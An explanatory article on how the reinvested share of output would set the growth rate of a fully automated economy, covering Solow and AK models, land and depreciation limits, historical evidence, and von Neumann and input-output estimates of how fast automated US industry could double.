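# Reinvestment rates and the savings share of a fully automated economy

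## What reinvestment means when machines do all the work

A factory that robots run without human help could make parts for another such factory, or it could make things that people use, such as food, furniture or medicine. Output that goes into the second factory can't be consumed this year, but that factory adds to what the economy can produce in every year it lasts. The reinvestment rate is the share of the whole economy's output that goes to replacing and adding productive capital instead of to consumption.

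In the standard theory of growth, a higher reinvestment rate makes a country richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate, because machines need workers and saving does not produce workers. An economy whose machines could do all the work, including building more machines, would not have that limit.

### Output, capital and wear

Output is what an economy produces in a year. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), which the World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* defines as the total income earned from producing goods and services in a territory over a given period. Capital is the stock of produced things that help to make other things, such as machines, factories, power lines, software, robots and the computers that run AI systems. Economists call these capital goods, and call the things people use up consumption goods. Investment is the part of a year's output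 that goes into the capital stock.

The depreciation rate, δ, is the fraction of an economy's capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If a country with 1,000 machines loses 100 in a year and builds 120, its gross investment is 120 machines and its net investment is 20. Its stock grows only by the net amount, to 1,020. Saving is income that its recipients do not consume. Gross saving likewise includes what pays for replacing lost capital, and net saving excludes it.

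Gross investment is much larger than net investment in practice. Private investors in the United States added $1.27 trillion to the capital stock in 2024 after depreciation of $3.99 trillion, according to *Gross and Net Domestic Investment by Major Type*, a national accounts table in the online statistics library DBnomics. About three quarters of gross private investment therefore only offset depreciation. An economy whose capital was mostly computer chips would probably need even more replacement, since chips go out of date much faster than buildings. The reinvestment rate, s, is a gross measure, so a positive rate does not guarantee growth.

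An economy is fully automated when machines and software can do every task in production, so that output no longer needs human labor. People could still work, and some might be paid for it. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that customers may still want humans to do. But production could expand without human workers, which is what matters for growth.

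### Why more saving does not bring lasting growth today

Economists once thought that saving controlled growth. Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 asked when an economy can grow steadily, and both found that the saving rate has to equal the growth rate of the labor force times the capital-output ratio, which is the amount of capital per unit of yearly output. If an economy needs four units of capital for each unit of output and its labor force grows by 2 percent a year, it has to save 8 percent of its income, not counting what it needs to replace worn-out capital. Many writers on development used this result as a guide to raising growth. They reasoned that if technology fixed the capital-output ratio, a poor country with idle workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate.

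In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), the economist Robert Solow recalled that the recipe had sounded implausible to him, though he could no longer remember exactly why. He had answered it in 1956 with the model in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, which drops the fixed ratio and lets an economy use more or fewer machines per worker.

A small example shows what follows. Take an economy with 100 workers, no population growth and no new inventions. One unit of output can serve either as a machine or as consumption. Let output equal the square root of machines times workers. Then 100 machines produce 100 units a year, 400 machines produce 200, and 900 machines produce 300. The second hundred units of output take 300 extra machines and the third take 500, because the same 100 workers are spread over more and more equipment. (Doubling the machines and the workers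 together would still double output.)

Suppose a tenth of the machines wear out each year and people reinvest 20 percent of output. With 400 machines, the economy produces 200 units and reinvests 40, just enough to replace the 40 machines that wear out, so the economy doesn't grow. Now suppose people reinvest 40 percent instead.

| Years after the change | Machines | Output | Reinvested | Worn out | Output growth over the previous year |
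|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 0% |
| 1 | 440 | 210 | 84 | 44 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 780 | 279 | 112 | 78 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 1,072 | 327 | 131 | 107 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1,477 | 384 | 154 | 148 | 0.2% |
| In the end | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 160 | 0% |

At first the economy builds twice as many machines as it loses, and output rises quickly. But wear rises in proportion to the number of machines while output rises more slowly, so wear catches up with reinvestment and growth slows to zero. People's consumption drops from 160 units to 120 at the start, passes its old level in the ninth year and ends at 240, 50% above where it started.

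The square root in this example makes output depend more on machines than it does in real economies. If capital's share of output is about a third, as it is today, doubling the saving rate eventually raises output by about 41 percent instead of 100. In both cases the rise eventually stops. Solow's general result is that a country that permanently raises its saving rate will grow faster for a while, but the lasting growth of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress, in the broadest sense of the term. In the developed world that progress has run at roughly 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

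### What changes when machines supply the labor

The results in the example depended on the number of workers staying fixed at 100, because saving could add machines but not people. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* says labor is likely the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up along with its output.

Suppose someone invents a robot that does one worker's job and costs as much to build as one machine. The economy that began with 400 machines and 100 workers can now produce the same 200 units with 400 machines and 100 robots, a capital stock of 500. If it builds another 500 units of capital in the same proportions, output doubles to 400. Each further 500 adds another 200, as long as nothing else runs short, because the workforce now grows along with the number of machines.

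Wear still grows in proportion to the capital stock, but now output does too. If reinvestment exceeds wear by some percentage of the stock in the first year, it exceeds it by the same percentage in the fiftieth. Trammell and Korinek describe the productivity of capital in this setting as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. The growth rate is that number times the reinvested share of output, minus the depreciation rate, so doubling the saving rate permanently raises growth. Solow distrusted the old prescription of saving more to grow faster, which assumed a country with idle workers. It works in a fully automated economy, which can always build the workers it lacks.

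Solow's model already allowed for this possibility. In *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, the economist Olivier de La Grandville points to the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace workers with capital. If the elasticity is above a certain threshold, income per person grows permanently faster than technology alone would allow, at a rate that depends on the share of income invested. Most estimates for today's economies are well below that threshold. In the evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite, the elasticity is no greater than one, which means that labor remains a bottleneck however much capital is added. AI would have to raise the elasticity, and Trammell and Korinek see whether and when it will as the central question.

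Saving can start to drive growth once machines can build more machines, even if people still do some other work. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots make capital goods but people are still needed to make consumption goods. The capital stock can then grow as fast as the reinvested share allows, but consumption lags behind it, and barely benefits if human labor is hard to replace in making consumption goods. Full automation removes this limit on consumption too.

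A harder objection is that land and minerals are also limited, and saving does not create more of them. If production needs them, each added robot eventually contributes less than the one before, just as each added machine did when workers were scarce. Trammell and Korinek show that a fully automated economy with a fixed amount of land has the same form as Solow's model, with land in place of labor. Strictly speaking, saving then affects the level of output but not its permanent growth rate, as Solow concluded.

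How much this matters depends on the fixed resource's share of income. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today, by the estimates that Trammell and Korinek use. With a 5 percent share and constant technology, doubling the saving rate eventually multiplies output by two to the nineteenth power, or about 520,000, rather than by two as in the example. If a tenth of capital wears out each year, output would take centuries to approach that level. The figure is not a forecast, since a scarce resource's share may well rise as everything else becomes abundant. But it shows that when the fixed input is small, the reinvestment rate can determine growth for a very long time, even where it has no effect in theory on the final growth rate.

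### Who saves, and how much economies reinvest now

Households save the income they do not spend, companies save the profits they do not pay out to shareholders, and governments save when their revenue exceeds their current spending. In a closed economy, one that does not trade or borrow abroad, their combined saving equals investment by definition. All output is somebody's income, and any output that nobody consumes goes into the capital stock, which includes unsold goods in warehouses.

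The equality holds for what people actually do, not for what they plan. Solow warned that trying to save twice as much does not double saving unless something also raises investment to match. If households cut their spending and no company wants to build, factories may sit idle. A theory of the reinvestment rate therefore has to explain both the decision not to consume and the decision to build, which are often made by different people.

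A single country can also borrow from others to invest more than it saves. In 2025 the United States saved 16.8 percent of its GDP and invested 21.4 percent, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Foreign lenders covered most of the difference, and errors in the statistics account for the rest. The world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. It saved 26.1 percent of its output and invested 25.8 percent, and the small gap is also due to measurement error.

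The world now reinvests about a quarter of what it produces. China reinvests far more, at 40.5 percent of GDP in 2024, down from 41.1 percent the year before, according to national statistics compiled by CEIC (*China Investment*). In a February 2026 report, IMF staff call China's economy "structurally over-reliant on investment" and link this to high household saving. The IMF traces that saving partly to an aging population and to thin public benefits, which lead people to put money aside for old age and illness. Many of these reasons for saving are unrelated to the return on machines and might not persist under full automation.

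These shares are a rough measure because they include more than the capital that produces other goods. The World Bank's definition of gross capital formation includes inventories and valuables, and fixed investment includes housing. A narrower count by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, covers infrastructure, non-residential buildings, machinery, software, and research and development (ITIF 2026). By that count, investment in 2024 was 31 percent of GDP in China and 17 percent in the United States. Much investment also only replaces existing capital. US gross private investment was 18.0 percent of GDP in 2024 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Shares of gross domestic product*), while private depreciation was 13.8 percent of gross domestic income (FRED, *Shares of gross domestic income*). That leaves roughly 4 percent for growth of the private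 capital stock.

In an economy that still depends on workers, a country that reinvests 20 percent of its output and one that reinvests 40 percent can eventually grow at the same rate. Under full automation, the country that reinvests more would keep growing faster, so the size of the share and who chooses it would matter much more than they do now. How fast would an automated economy grow at a given share, and how fast could it grow if people consumed only what production requires? How high have governments and markets pushed the share in the past, and what did people give up for it? Once wages are no longer the main source of income, the decision might fall to the owners of the machines, to the AI systems that run their companies, or to governments that tax output and pay it out to citizens. Would any of them reinvest more than the quarter of output that the world reinvests today, and would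 competition leave them much choice?

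## How the reinvested share sets the growth rate

The growth rate of a fully automated economy depends on the reinvestment rate s, the depreciation rate δ and capital productivity A, the output one unit of capital yields in a year.

### The growth formula

In an AK economy, output Y is proportional to the capital stock K:

Y = AK

Labor doesn't appear because machines do all the work, and A is a constant because adding machines does not lower what each of them yields. People reinvest sY and consume the rest, while wear removes δK. Over a year the stock changes by

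change in K = sY − δK = sAK − δK = (sA − δ)K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate, g:

g = sA − δ

Output is always A times the capital stock, so it grows at the same rate as capital, and so does consumption as long as s stays constant. The growth rate does not depend on K, so a large automated economy grows as fast as a small one.

In the standard example, each machine produces 0.7 units of output a year (A = 0.7) and 10 percent of machines wear out (δ = 0.1), so 100 machines produce 70 units. If people reinvest 25 percent of that output, they add 17.5 machines. Ten wear out, so the stock grows by 7.5 percent. The table also shows economies in which capital is half as productive (A = 0.35) or in which producing one unit of output a year takes four units of capital (A = 0.25).

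| Reinvestment rate | Growth, A = 0.7 | Doubling time, A = 0.7 | Growth, A = 0.35 | Growth, A = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3% | none | −6.5% | −7.5% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 9.2 years | −1.3% | −3.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.8 years | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.2 years | 25% | 15% |
| Rate that keeps output constant | 14% | | 29% | 40% |

The doubling times assume that a new machine starts producing as soon as it exists. If it only started producing the next year, the doubling times would be 9.6, 3.1, 2.0 and 1.5 years.

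Growth rises more than proportionally with the reinvestment rate s. In the standard example, doubling s from 25 to 50 percent more than triples growth, because the first 14 percent of output (δ/A) only replaces worn-out capital. The economy shrinks if it reinvests less than that. In the economy with A = 0.35, which has a higher threshold, reinvesting a quarter of output, as the world does today, would not maintain the capital stock.

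Raising the reinvested share from 25 to 50 percent cuts consumption by a third at first. But consumption then grows 17.5 percentage points faster, so after about 2.3 years it catches up with the path it would otherwise have followed, and after ten years it is nearly four times as high as on that path. At 100 percent there is no consumption, and growth equals the net return on capital, A − δ. The standard example's 60 percent is close to the lower of two ceilings on the reinvested share, 59 and 95 percent, that *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) derives from US industry data.

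The value of A depends heavily on what it costs to build a machine that replaces a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the cost at about $15,000, using the price of computer chips and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, with negligible depreciation, an economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output grows by 30 percent a year, which implies an A of about 1.5. If replacing a brain takes ten times as much computation, which they consider possible, A falls to about 0.3, and the economy would have to reinvest everything to grow that fast. They left out the cost of robot bodies, which would lower A, and future declines in chip prices, which would raise it.

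### Economies where people still work

People might go on working after machines could replace them. Trammell and Korinek begin with the case in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Here L is the number of workers and B is what each of them produces. Suppose 100 machines produce 70 units and people produce another 70. If the economy reinvests a quarter of the total, it builds 35 machines and loses 10, so the stock grows by 25 percent and output by 12.5 percent. Growth is faster than 7.5 percent because part of what people produce also goes into machines. But people's 70 units become a smaller share of the total over time, so growth falls toward 7.5 percent. At a reinvestment rate of 10 percent, which is too low to maintain the capital stock in the standard example, this economy grows to about 233 machines and then stops.

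Machines might also be close but imperfect substitutes for people ("gross substitutes", meaning the elasticity of substitution is above one). Output per machine then falls toward a floor as machines multiply, and in the long run this floor replaces A in the growth formula. Under full automation the floor is above zero, because machines could do everything by themselves, but it may be low.

Suppose, for example, that the elasticity is two and that output is

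Y = (½√(0.7K) + ½√70)²

where the 70 stands for the contribution of a fixed workforce. With 100 machines this economy produces 70 units, as in the standard example. As machines multiply, output per machine falls from 0.7 toward 0.175. An economy that reinvests half its output starts with 25 percent growth and stops growing once it has about 210 times as much capital. To grow forever it would have to reinvest more than 57 percent. Workers do better here than under perfect substitution, where more machines leave wages unchanged. Trammell and Korinek note that wages rise rapidly with output when machines still complement people slightly.

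If machines can build machines but consumption goods still require people, s is the share of capital that makes more capital. Trammell and Korinek work through this intermediate case, in which consumption grows at a fixed fraction of capital's growth rate. If the fraction is a third, raising s from 25 to 50 percent lifts consumption growth from 2.5 to 8.3 percent in the standard example, compared with a rise from 7.5 to 25 percent under full automation. Consumption also falls less at first, by about 13 percent instead of a third.

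Technological progress that raises A makes growth accelerate even if s stays constant. If A rises by 2 percent a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and an economy that reinvests 25 percent then accumulates capital as fast as one that reinvested 50 percent at the start. Automation would also give inventors more reason to improve machines. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, where making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers.

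### Land and the very long run

If production needs land, the reinvestment rate affects the level of output in the long run but not its growth rate. In Trammell and Korinek's model, when land receives a constant share of income, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by that share. If land's share is 5 percent, technological progress of 1 percent a year supports growth of 20 percent a year.

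Without progress, growth slowly fades to zero. The next table adds a 5 percent land share to the standard example and holds technology constant.

| Years from the start | Output growth, 25% reinvested | Output growth, 50% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 23.8% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 7.3% |

After a century, the economy that reinvests half its output still grows more than twice as fast. As the economists Sachs and Warner put it, "a level effect can appear as a growth effect for long periods of time" (quoted in Lebre de Freitas, *Economic Growth Models*, 2024).

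Other limits would probably constrain growth before the end of the table. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the economy that reinvests half would need all of that sunlight after about 50 years, and the one that reinvests a quarter would need it after about 280. Growth would also stop sooner if producers could not find ways to use less land per unit of output, because land's share of income would rise toward 100 percent.

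### What past economies show

The AK model is older than the debate about AI. The textbook writers Aghion and Howitt trace it to the idea that people learn by doing as they accumulate capital, and that this learning offsets the falling return on additional machines. If that were true of ordinary economies, a country that permanently raised its investment rate would have a permanently higher growth rate.

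In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) looked for this effect in 15 rich countries after 1950. Investment in durable equipment rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of GDP in the United States between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, and from 3.4 to 9.8 percent in Japan. Growth did not rise with it, and in several countries it fell. US growth has been so steady that a trend line fitted to the years from 1880 to 1929 predicts income per person in 1987 to within about 5 percent. Jones also estimated that a permanent rise in investment stops affecting growth within eight to ten years. For each additional percentage point of GDP invested, output per person ended up about 1.1 percent higher, slightly below the 1.3 to 2 percent that Solow's model implies.

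Ellen McGrattan replied in 1998 that investment and growth do move together over longer periods. Ejarque and Reis (2003), in *The Poverty of Linear Nations*, trace the disagreement to method. Jones studied short-run departures from an economy's long-run path, whereas McGrattan averaged the data over several years. In their view, such averages cannot distinguish an AK economy from one still adjusting toward its long-run path. They tested data on 24 countries from 1951 to 2000 and found it largely inconsistent with the AK model.

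Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2004), in *Capital Accumulation and Growth*, found the opposite in data on 98 countries from 1960 to 1998, with a higher investment share predicting faster growth even in the long run. They also identified a statistical problem in estimates like Jones's. A temporary boom raises growth in one year and lowers it in the next, so a regression that uses last year's growth to explain this year's can be biased. Their method corrects for this and for lasting differences between countries, such as better institutions, that might raise both investment and growth.

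The evidence on past economies is mixed, though steady growth in the richest countries is hard to reconcile with the AK model. But all of these economies needed workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital to be a poor substitute for labor, at least in the United States. If that is right, we would expect Jones's result, and we can infer little from it about an economy that can do without workers.

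Automation would also slow the economy's adjustment to a change in the savings rate. In Solow's model with 10 percent depreciation and no other source of growth, the gap between the capital-output ratio and its final value halves about every 10 years if capital receives a third of income, and about every 139 years if it receives 95 percent. A change in the savings rate could therefore affect growth for many generations under automation, much longer than it does today.

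Jones and Tonetti find that even when machines do most tasks, the tasks people still perform limit output. The growth formula is therefore of little use for the years before the last essential tasks are automated, and the historical record is a better guide to a nearly automated economy.

### Is the AK economy a special case?

Output stays proportional to capital only if doubling the capital stock exactly doubles output. If output is AK^α, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital, then α must equal one. If α is slightly below one, growth from accumulation eventually stops, and if it is above one, growth accelerates without limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls this a knife edge and argues that economists usually treat AK models as toys because diminishing returns are close to a bedrock principle of economics.

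This is a strong objection to the original AK model, in which learning had to offset diminishing returns by exactly the right amount. An automated economy doesn't depend on that coincidence, because copying every factory, robot and computer should double output. Trammell and Korinek show how this can happen even where production requires both equipment and labor. At first, producers build only equipment, and its return falls relative to wages. Once wages are high enough to make robots worth building, producers add both, and from then on output rises linearly with total capital. Only inputs that nobody can copy, such as land, push α below one. In the land example α was 0.95, and growth took centuries to fade.

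Research could compensate for an even lower α. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy that reinvests in new ideas as well as in machines. They use an estimate that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent, because research becomes harder over time. Even then, growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that the 0.32 figure would hold as AI researchers multiply and expects it to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough, though no economy has tested this.

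Replying to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that capital can grow without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting, however large the capital stock is. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers demand another 3 percent, they will keep adding capital only if it yields at least 33 percent a year.

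The standard example's A of 0.7 exceeds that threshold, but the higher depreciation would lower its growth rates. With δ at 0.3, reinvesting 25 percent would shrink the economy by 12.5 percent a year, and reinvesting 50 percent would yield growth of only 5 percent. The share needed to keep the economy from shrinking would rise from 14 to 43 percent, more than China invests today.

This calculation is too pessimistic, however, because obsolescence is mostly a loss of value, not capacity. Suppose a new chip costs the same as last year's and computes 25 percent more. The old chip loses a fifth of its value, but it still computes as much as before, and each unit of output reinvested now buys 25 percent more computing power. Raising δ to account for obsolescence while holding A constant includes the value that old capital loses to progress but omits the extra capacity that new investment buys.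 *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whose estimates assume constant technology, makes the related point that a large share of measured depreciation is obsolescence, which would not occur without progress.

Some obsolescence does destroy capacity, because owners will scrap a working chip if its electricity or its place in a data center is worth more than what it computes. Obsolescence also matters to an investor who has to recover the price of a chip before a better one arrives, even if the economy as a whole gains. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with 30 percent depreciation, an economy could still grow by 30 percent a year if it reinvested 40 percent of output. That depends on their high estimate of A, the annual output per unit of capital. If A were 0.7, the same growth would require reinvesting 86 percent of output.

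## The fastest growth possible if everything is reinvested

The standard example grows by 60 percent a year when people consume nothing, but that figure depends on the assumption that each unit of capital yields 0.7 units of output. A real economy's limit depends on how much steel, electricity, machinery and construction work its industries need to expand. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1930s how to find that limit. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied the method to US production data and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the detailed estimates.

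### A model with two goods

Von Neumann imagined a closed economy in which producers make every good out of other goods and can use only what they made earlier. De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi (2012) call this last condition crucial in *Von Neumann's growth model*. Doubling the inputs of any process doubles its output. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which the economy can expand its supply of every good equally, period after period, if producers run each process at the level that maximizes this growth.

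In a simple example, an economy has two goods, machines and steel. A machine in a steel mill makes 3 tons of steel a year, and a machine in a workshop turns 2 tons of steel a year into one new machine. Ore is free, machines never wear out and unused steel can be stored. The economy starts with 100 machines and 100 tons of steel, and puts half the machines in mills and half in workshops. Over the first year, the workshops use all 100 tons to build 50 machines, while the mills make 150 tons. The second year begins with 150 machines and 150 tons of steel, so the economy has grown by 50 percent and can do so again.

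No other mix can sustain that pace. If 60 of the 100 machines work in mills, the workshops build only 40 new ones and unused steel piles up. If 60 work in workshops, they build 60 new machines, but the mills make only 120 tons of steel, and the workshops would need 192 tons to increase the number of machines by 60% again the next year.

At the best mix, the return on capital also equals the growth rate, as it does in an AK economy that reinvests everything. If a ton of steel costs a sixth as much as a machine, both the mills and the workshops earn 50 percent a year on what they use.

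De Martino and colleagues review results for large economies whose production processes use randomly chosen recipes. When there are many more processes than goods, the fastest-growing economy runs only a small fraction of its processes. It reinvests nearly all of its output, leaving little to consume.

### From two goods to 398 sectors

Real industries buy from hundreds of others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record these purchases. In 1945 he used them to project US steel needs for 1950, and his projection came within a couple of percentage points. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis now compiles such tables from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every five years. The most recent detailed set covers 2017.

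The tables show what each industry uses up, such as the aluminum that goes into an aircraft. An industry that wants to grow also needs more presses, buildings and trucks, so the calculation adds data on capital stocks and depreciation. Along a path of steady growth with no consumption, the outputs have to satisfy

x = Mx + Wx + gCx

Here x lists the output of each sector. For each dollar of a sector's output, M gives the materials and services used up, W gives the capital goods needed to replace what wears out, and C gives the total capital needed. If every sector grows at the rate g, gCx of output goes to new capital. With a single sector that uses no materials, C is 1/A and W is δ/A, and the equation reduces to the earlier result for full reinvestment, g = A − δ.

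With many sectors, the equation determines both the growth rate and the mix of industries. Rearranged, it becomes

(I − M − W)⁻¹Cx = (1/g)x

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem: the solution x is a mix of outputs that the matrix on the left rescales without changing its proportions. If every sector depends on every other, directly or through suppliers, only one such mix has no negative outputs, and its g is the von Neumann growth rate.

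*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest possible growth under full reinvestment for a US economy divided into 398 sectors. The capital data are coarser than the purchase data and cover only about 70 industries, so each sector uses the capital intensity of its broader industry. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities to $27 trillion of private capital, because private industry depends on this infrastructure.

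Robots and computers then replace the workers. He assumes that a robot with a $30,000 body works around the clock and replaces about four full-time employees. An AI server, with its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130. The estimate of 130 depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that spans four orders of magnitude.

The table shows the annual growth rate as he adds each cost. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. In the last column, they never stop.

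| Costs included | Current operation | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |

These rates compound continuously. At 0.56, output doubles in 1.2 years and grows by 75 percent in a year. The rates fall by roughly half if the economy saves the share that is optimal in a standard economic model instead of reinvesting everything.

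Robots and computers look cheap at these prices and barely slow growth. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times the computation, Binder's figures imply that growth at current operation would fall from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years. That is a sizable effect, though Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not change the result much.

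Construction lags slow growth because a half-built factory ties up materials that could already be producing more capital, and they matter more the faster the economy grows. If new capital takes τ years to start working, the growth rate of an AK economy with full reinvestment solves g = Ae^(−gτ) − δ. In the standard example, a lag of half a year lowers growth from 60 to about 46 percent. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Most factories today take one to two years to build, but materials arrive gradually and wait on average only about half that time, so six months is plausible if robot crews build quickly.

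The allowance for mining and fuels is harder to accept. It doubles the capital that extraction needs per unit of output, to cover both poorer deposits and a move away from fossil fuels. Poorer metal ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, by the series' estimates. Oil is a larger problem, because building five times today's capital stock with current methods would take more oil than remains in the ground. A separate calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces fossil fuels completely. At emergency operation and projected 2030 costs, and before counting construction lags, nuclear power lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers it to 0.45. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so a reliable solar grid would cost more. The table's 0.59 is therefore too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, and Binder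 himself expects such an economy to take closer to two years than one to double.

The US is typical of rich economies. The series repeats the calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using 45 broader sectors and assuming free labor. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, while Japan has 0.50 and France 0.68. Ireland and the United Kingdom have higher rates, but Binder excludes them because their data are faulty. The remaining countries average 0.54. The US rate is also 0.54 by this method, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables, so using broad sectors seems to understate growth slightly. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, likewise conclude that fully automated infrastructure could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology.

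### Why saving more money is not enough

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and today's economies are far from that mix.

| Sector | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
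| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Suppose Americans suddenly stopped going to restaurants and invested the money in factories. Restaurants can't make lathes, so the extra money would at first mostly bid up the price of the few machines that existing plants can build. The Soviet economist Grigorii Fel'dman built a growth model around this limit in 1928.

The two-good economy has the same problem if it starts with 100 machines but only 20 tons of steel. That is enough steel for only 10 machines to work in workshops, so the economy builds 10 new machines in the first year instead of 50, even though it consumes nothing. The other 90 machines make 270 tons of steel. If the economy divides its machines better between workshops and steelmaking in the second year, it can reach 192 machines and 192 tons, and then grow by 50 percent a year.

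Correcting the mix first is the best plan for almost any distant goal. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because the quickest way between two distant towns is often to drive to the highway, stay on it for most of the trip and leave it near the end. Suppose the two-good economy starts with 100 machines and 100 tons of steel, and a planner wants as much steel as possible after ten years. Making only steel from the start yields 3,100 tons. Growing in balance for eight years and then using every machine to make steel for the last two yields about 17,900 tons.

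Under the theorem, the fastest-growing mix matters even to people who care only about consumption, if they plan far enough ahead. The theorem does not apply to a plan of two or three years, which may end before the investment in a better mix pays off.

### How fast the mix could change

Binder modeled the US economy as 71 sectors to estimate how long the change would take. At each moment, a planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to add more. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows, and people's consumption can't fall below today's level. Full reinvestment in this model therefore means reinvesting everything beyond what people consume now.

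He measures progress by electricity and other utilities, because all production needs energy and utilities are the slowest essential sector to expand. They are already large and need a great deal of capital, while machinery and metal production start small and double within months. The next table shows how long utilities take to double if every plant runs around the clock.

| Limit on the share of GDP reinvested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
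|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Construction lags delay growth more here than low saving does. Operating hours also matter. At current utilization, the first doubling takes 4.3 years instead of 2.4, even without lags or a limit on saving.

Raising the reinvested share above about 70 percent barely speeds up growth in the early years, because capital-goods industries can't expand any faster. The need to maintain consumption also contributes. Even with no limit on reinvestment, the share takes until the second year to pass 60 percent and until the fourth to approach 90 percent. A 70 percent limit therefore makes little difference before utilities have doubled.

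Deeper cuts in consumption probably wouldn't speed up growth much, since most of what people consume comes from industries that can't make capital goods. Durable goods such as cars and appliances are the most likely exception, but they account for less than 2 percent of consumption, and postponing purchases of them has a negligible effect in the model. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most.

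Saving matters more as the mix improves. Without construction lags, utilities quadruple after 3.8 years with no limit on reinvestment, after 4.5 years with a 50 percent limit, and after 6.6 years with a 30 percent limit. The gap between no limit and a 30 percent limit grows from 1.4 years at the first doubling to 2.8 years at the second.

Consumption can't rise immediately, because several industries already send their whole surplus to consumers and have to expand first, but it doesn't have to stay flat for long. In one run where consumption grows steadily after a one-year delay, utilities still double in about 3.2 years. As in the standard example, economies that reinvest 60 to 80 percent of output overtake low-saving ones in consumption within a few years and are far ahead by the eighth.

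A simpler calculation separates the saving of the old economy from the saving of the new one. Suppose investors divert a fraction f of today's GDP, Y, into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. After t years its capital is

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

The diverted fraction f only scales this path up or down, while g determines how steeply it rises. If investors divert 13 percent of GDP, about what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve. So a society could save very little and still see explosive growth, as long as the owners of the automated sector keep reinvesting its output. This version ignores shortages of particular capital goods, so it probably understates the early delays.

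### Objections to the estimates

All these figures assume that producers keep using 2017 methods. Binder considers this conservative, because companies chose those methods for an economy in which workers are expensive and capital is cheap. An automated factory needs no offices or payroll department, and a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful if the economy doubles every year. When he lets producers adapt, using only methods that exist or once existed, his central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy doubles every four to eight months.

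Some of the gain comes from returning to older methods. If labor is treated as free, the von Neumann rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with machines and now needs more capital per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill that needs many workers and little equipment could be a good investment once robots are cheap. The estimates for shorter-lived equipment are much less certain, because they rest on rough engineering guesses about how far each kind of capital could be simplified.

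Assuming fixed production methods could also make the estimates too optimistic. Averages for existing plants may not hold when an industry has to grow many times larger, and data for a broad sector can miss a shortage of one specialized product.

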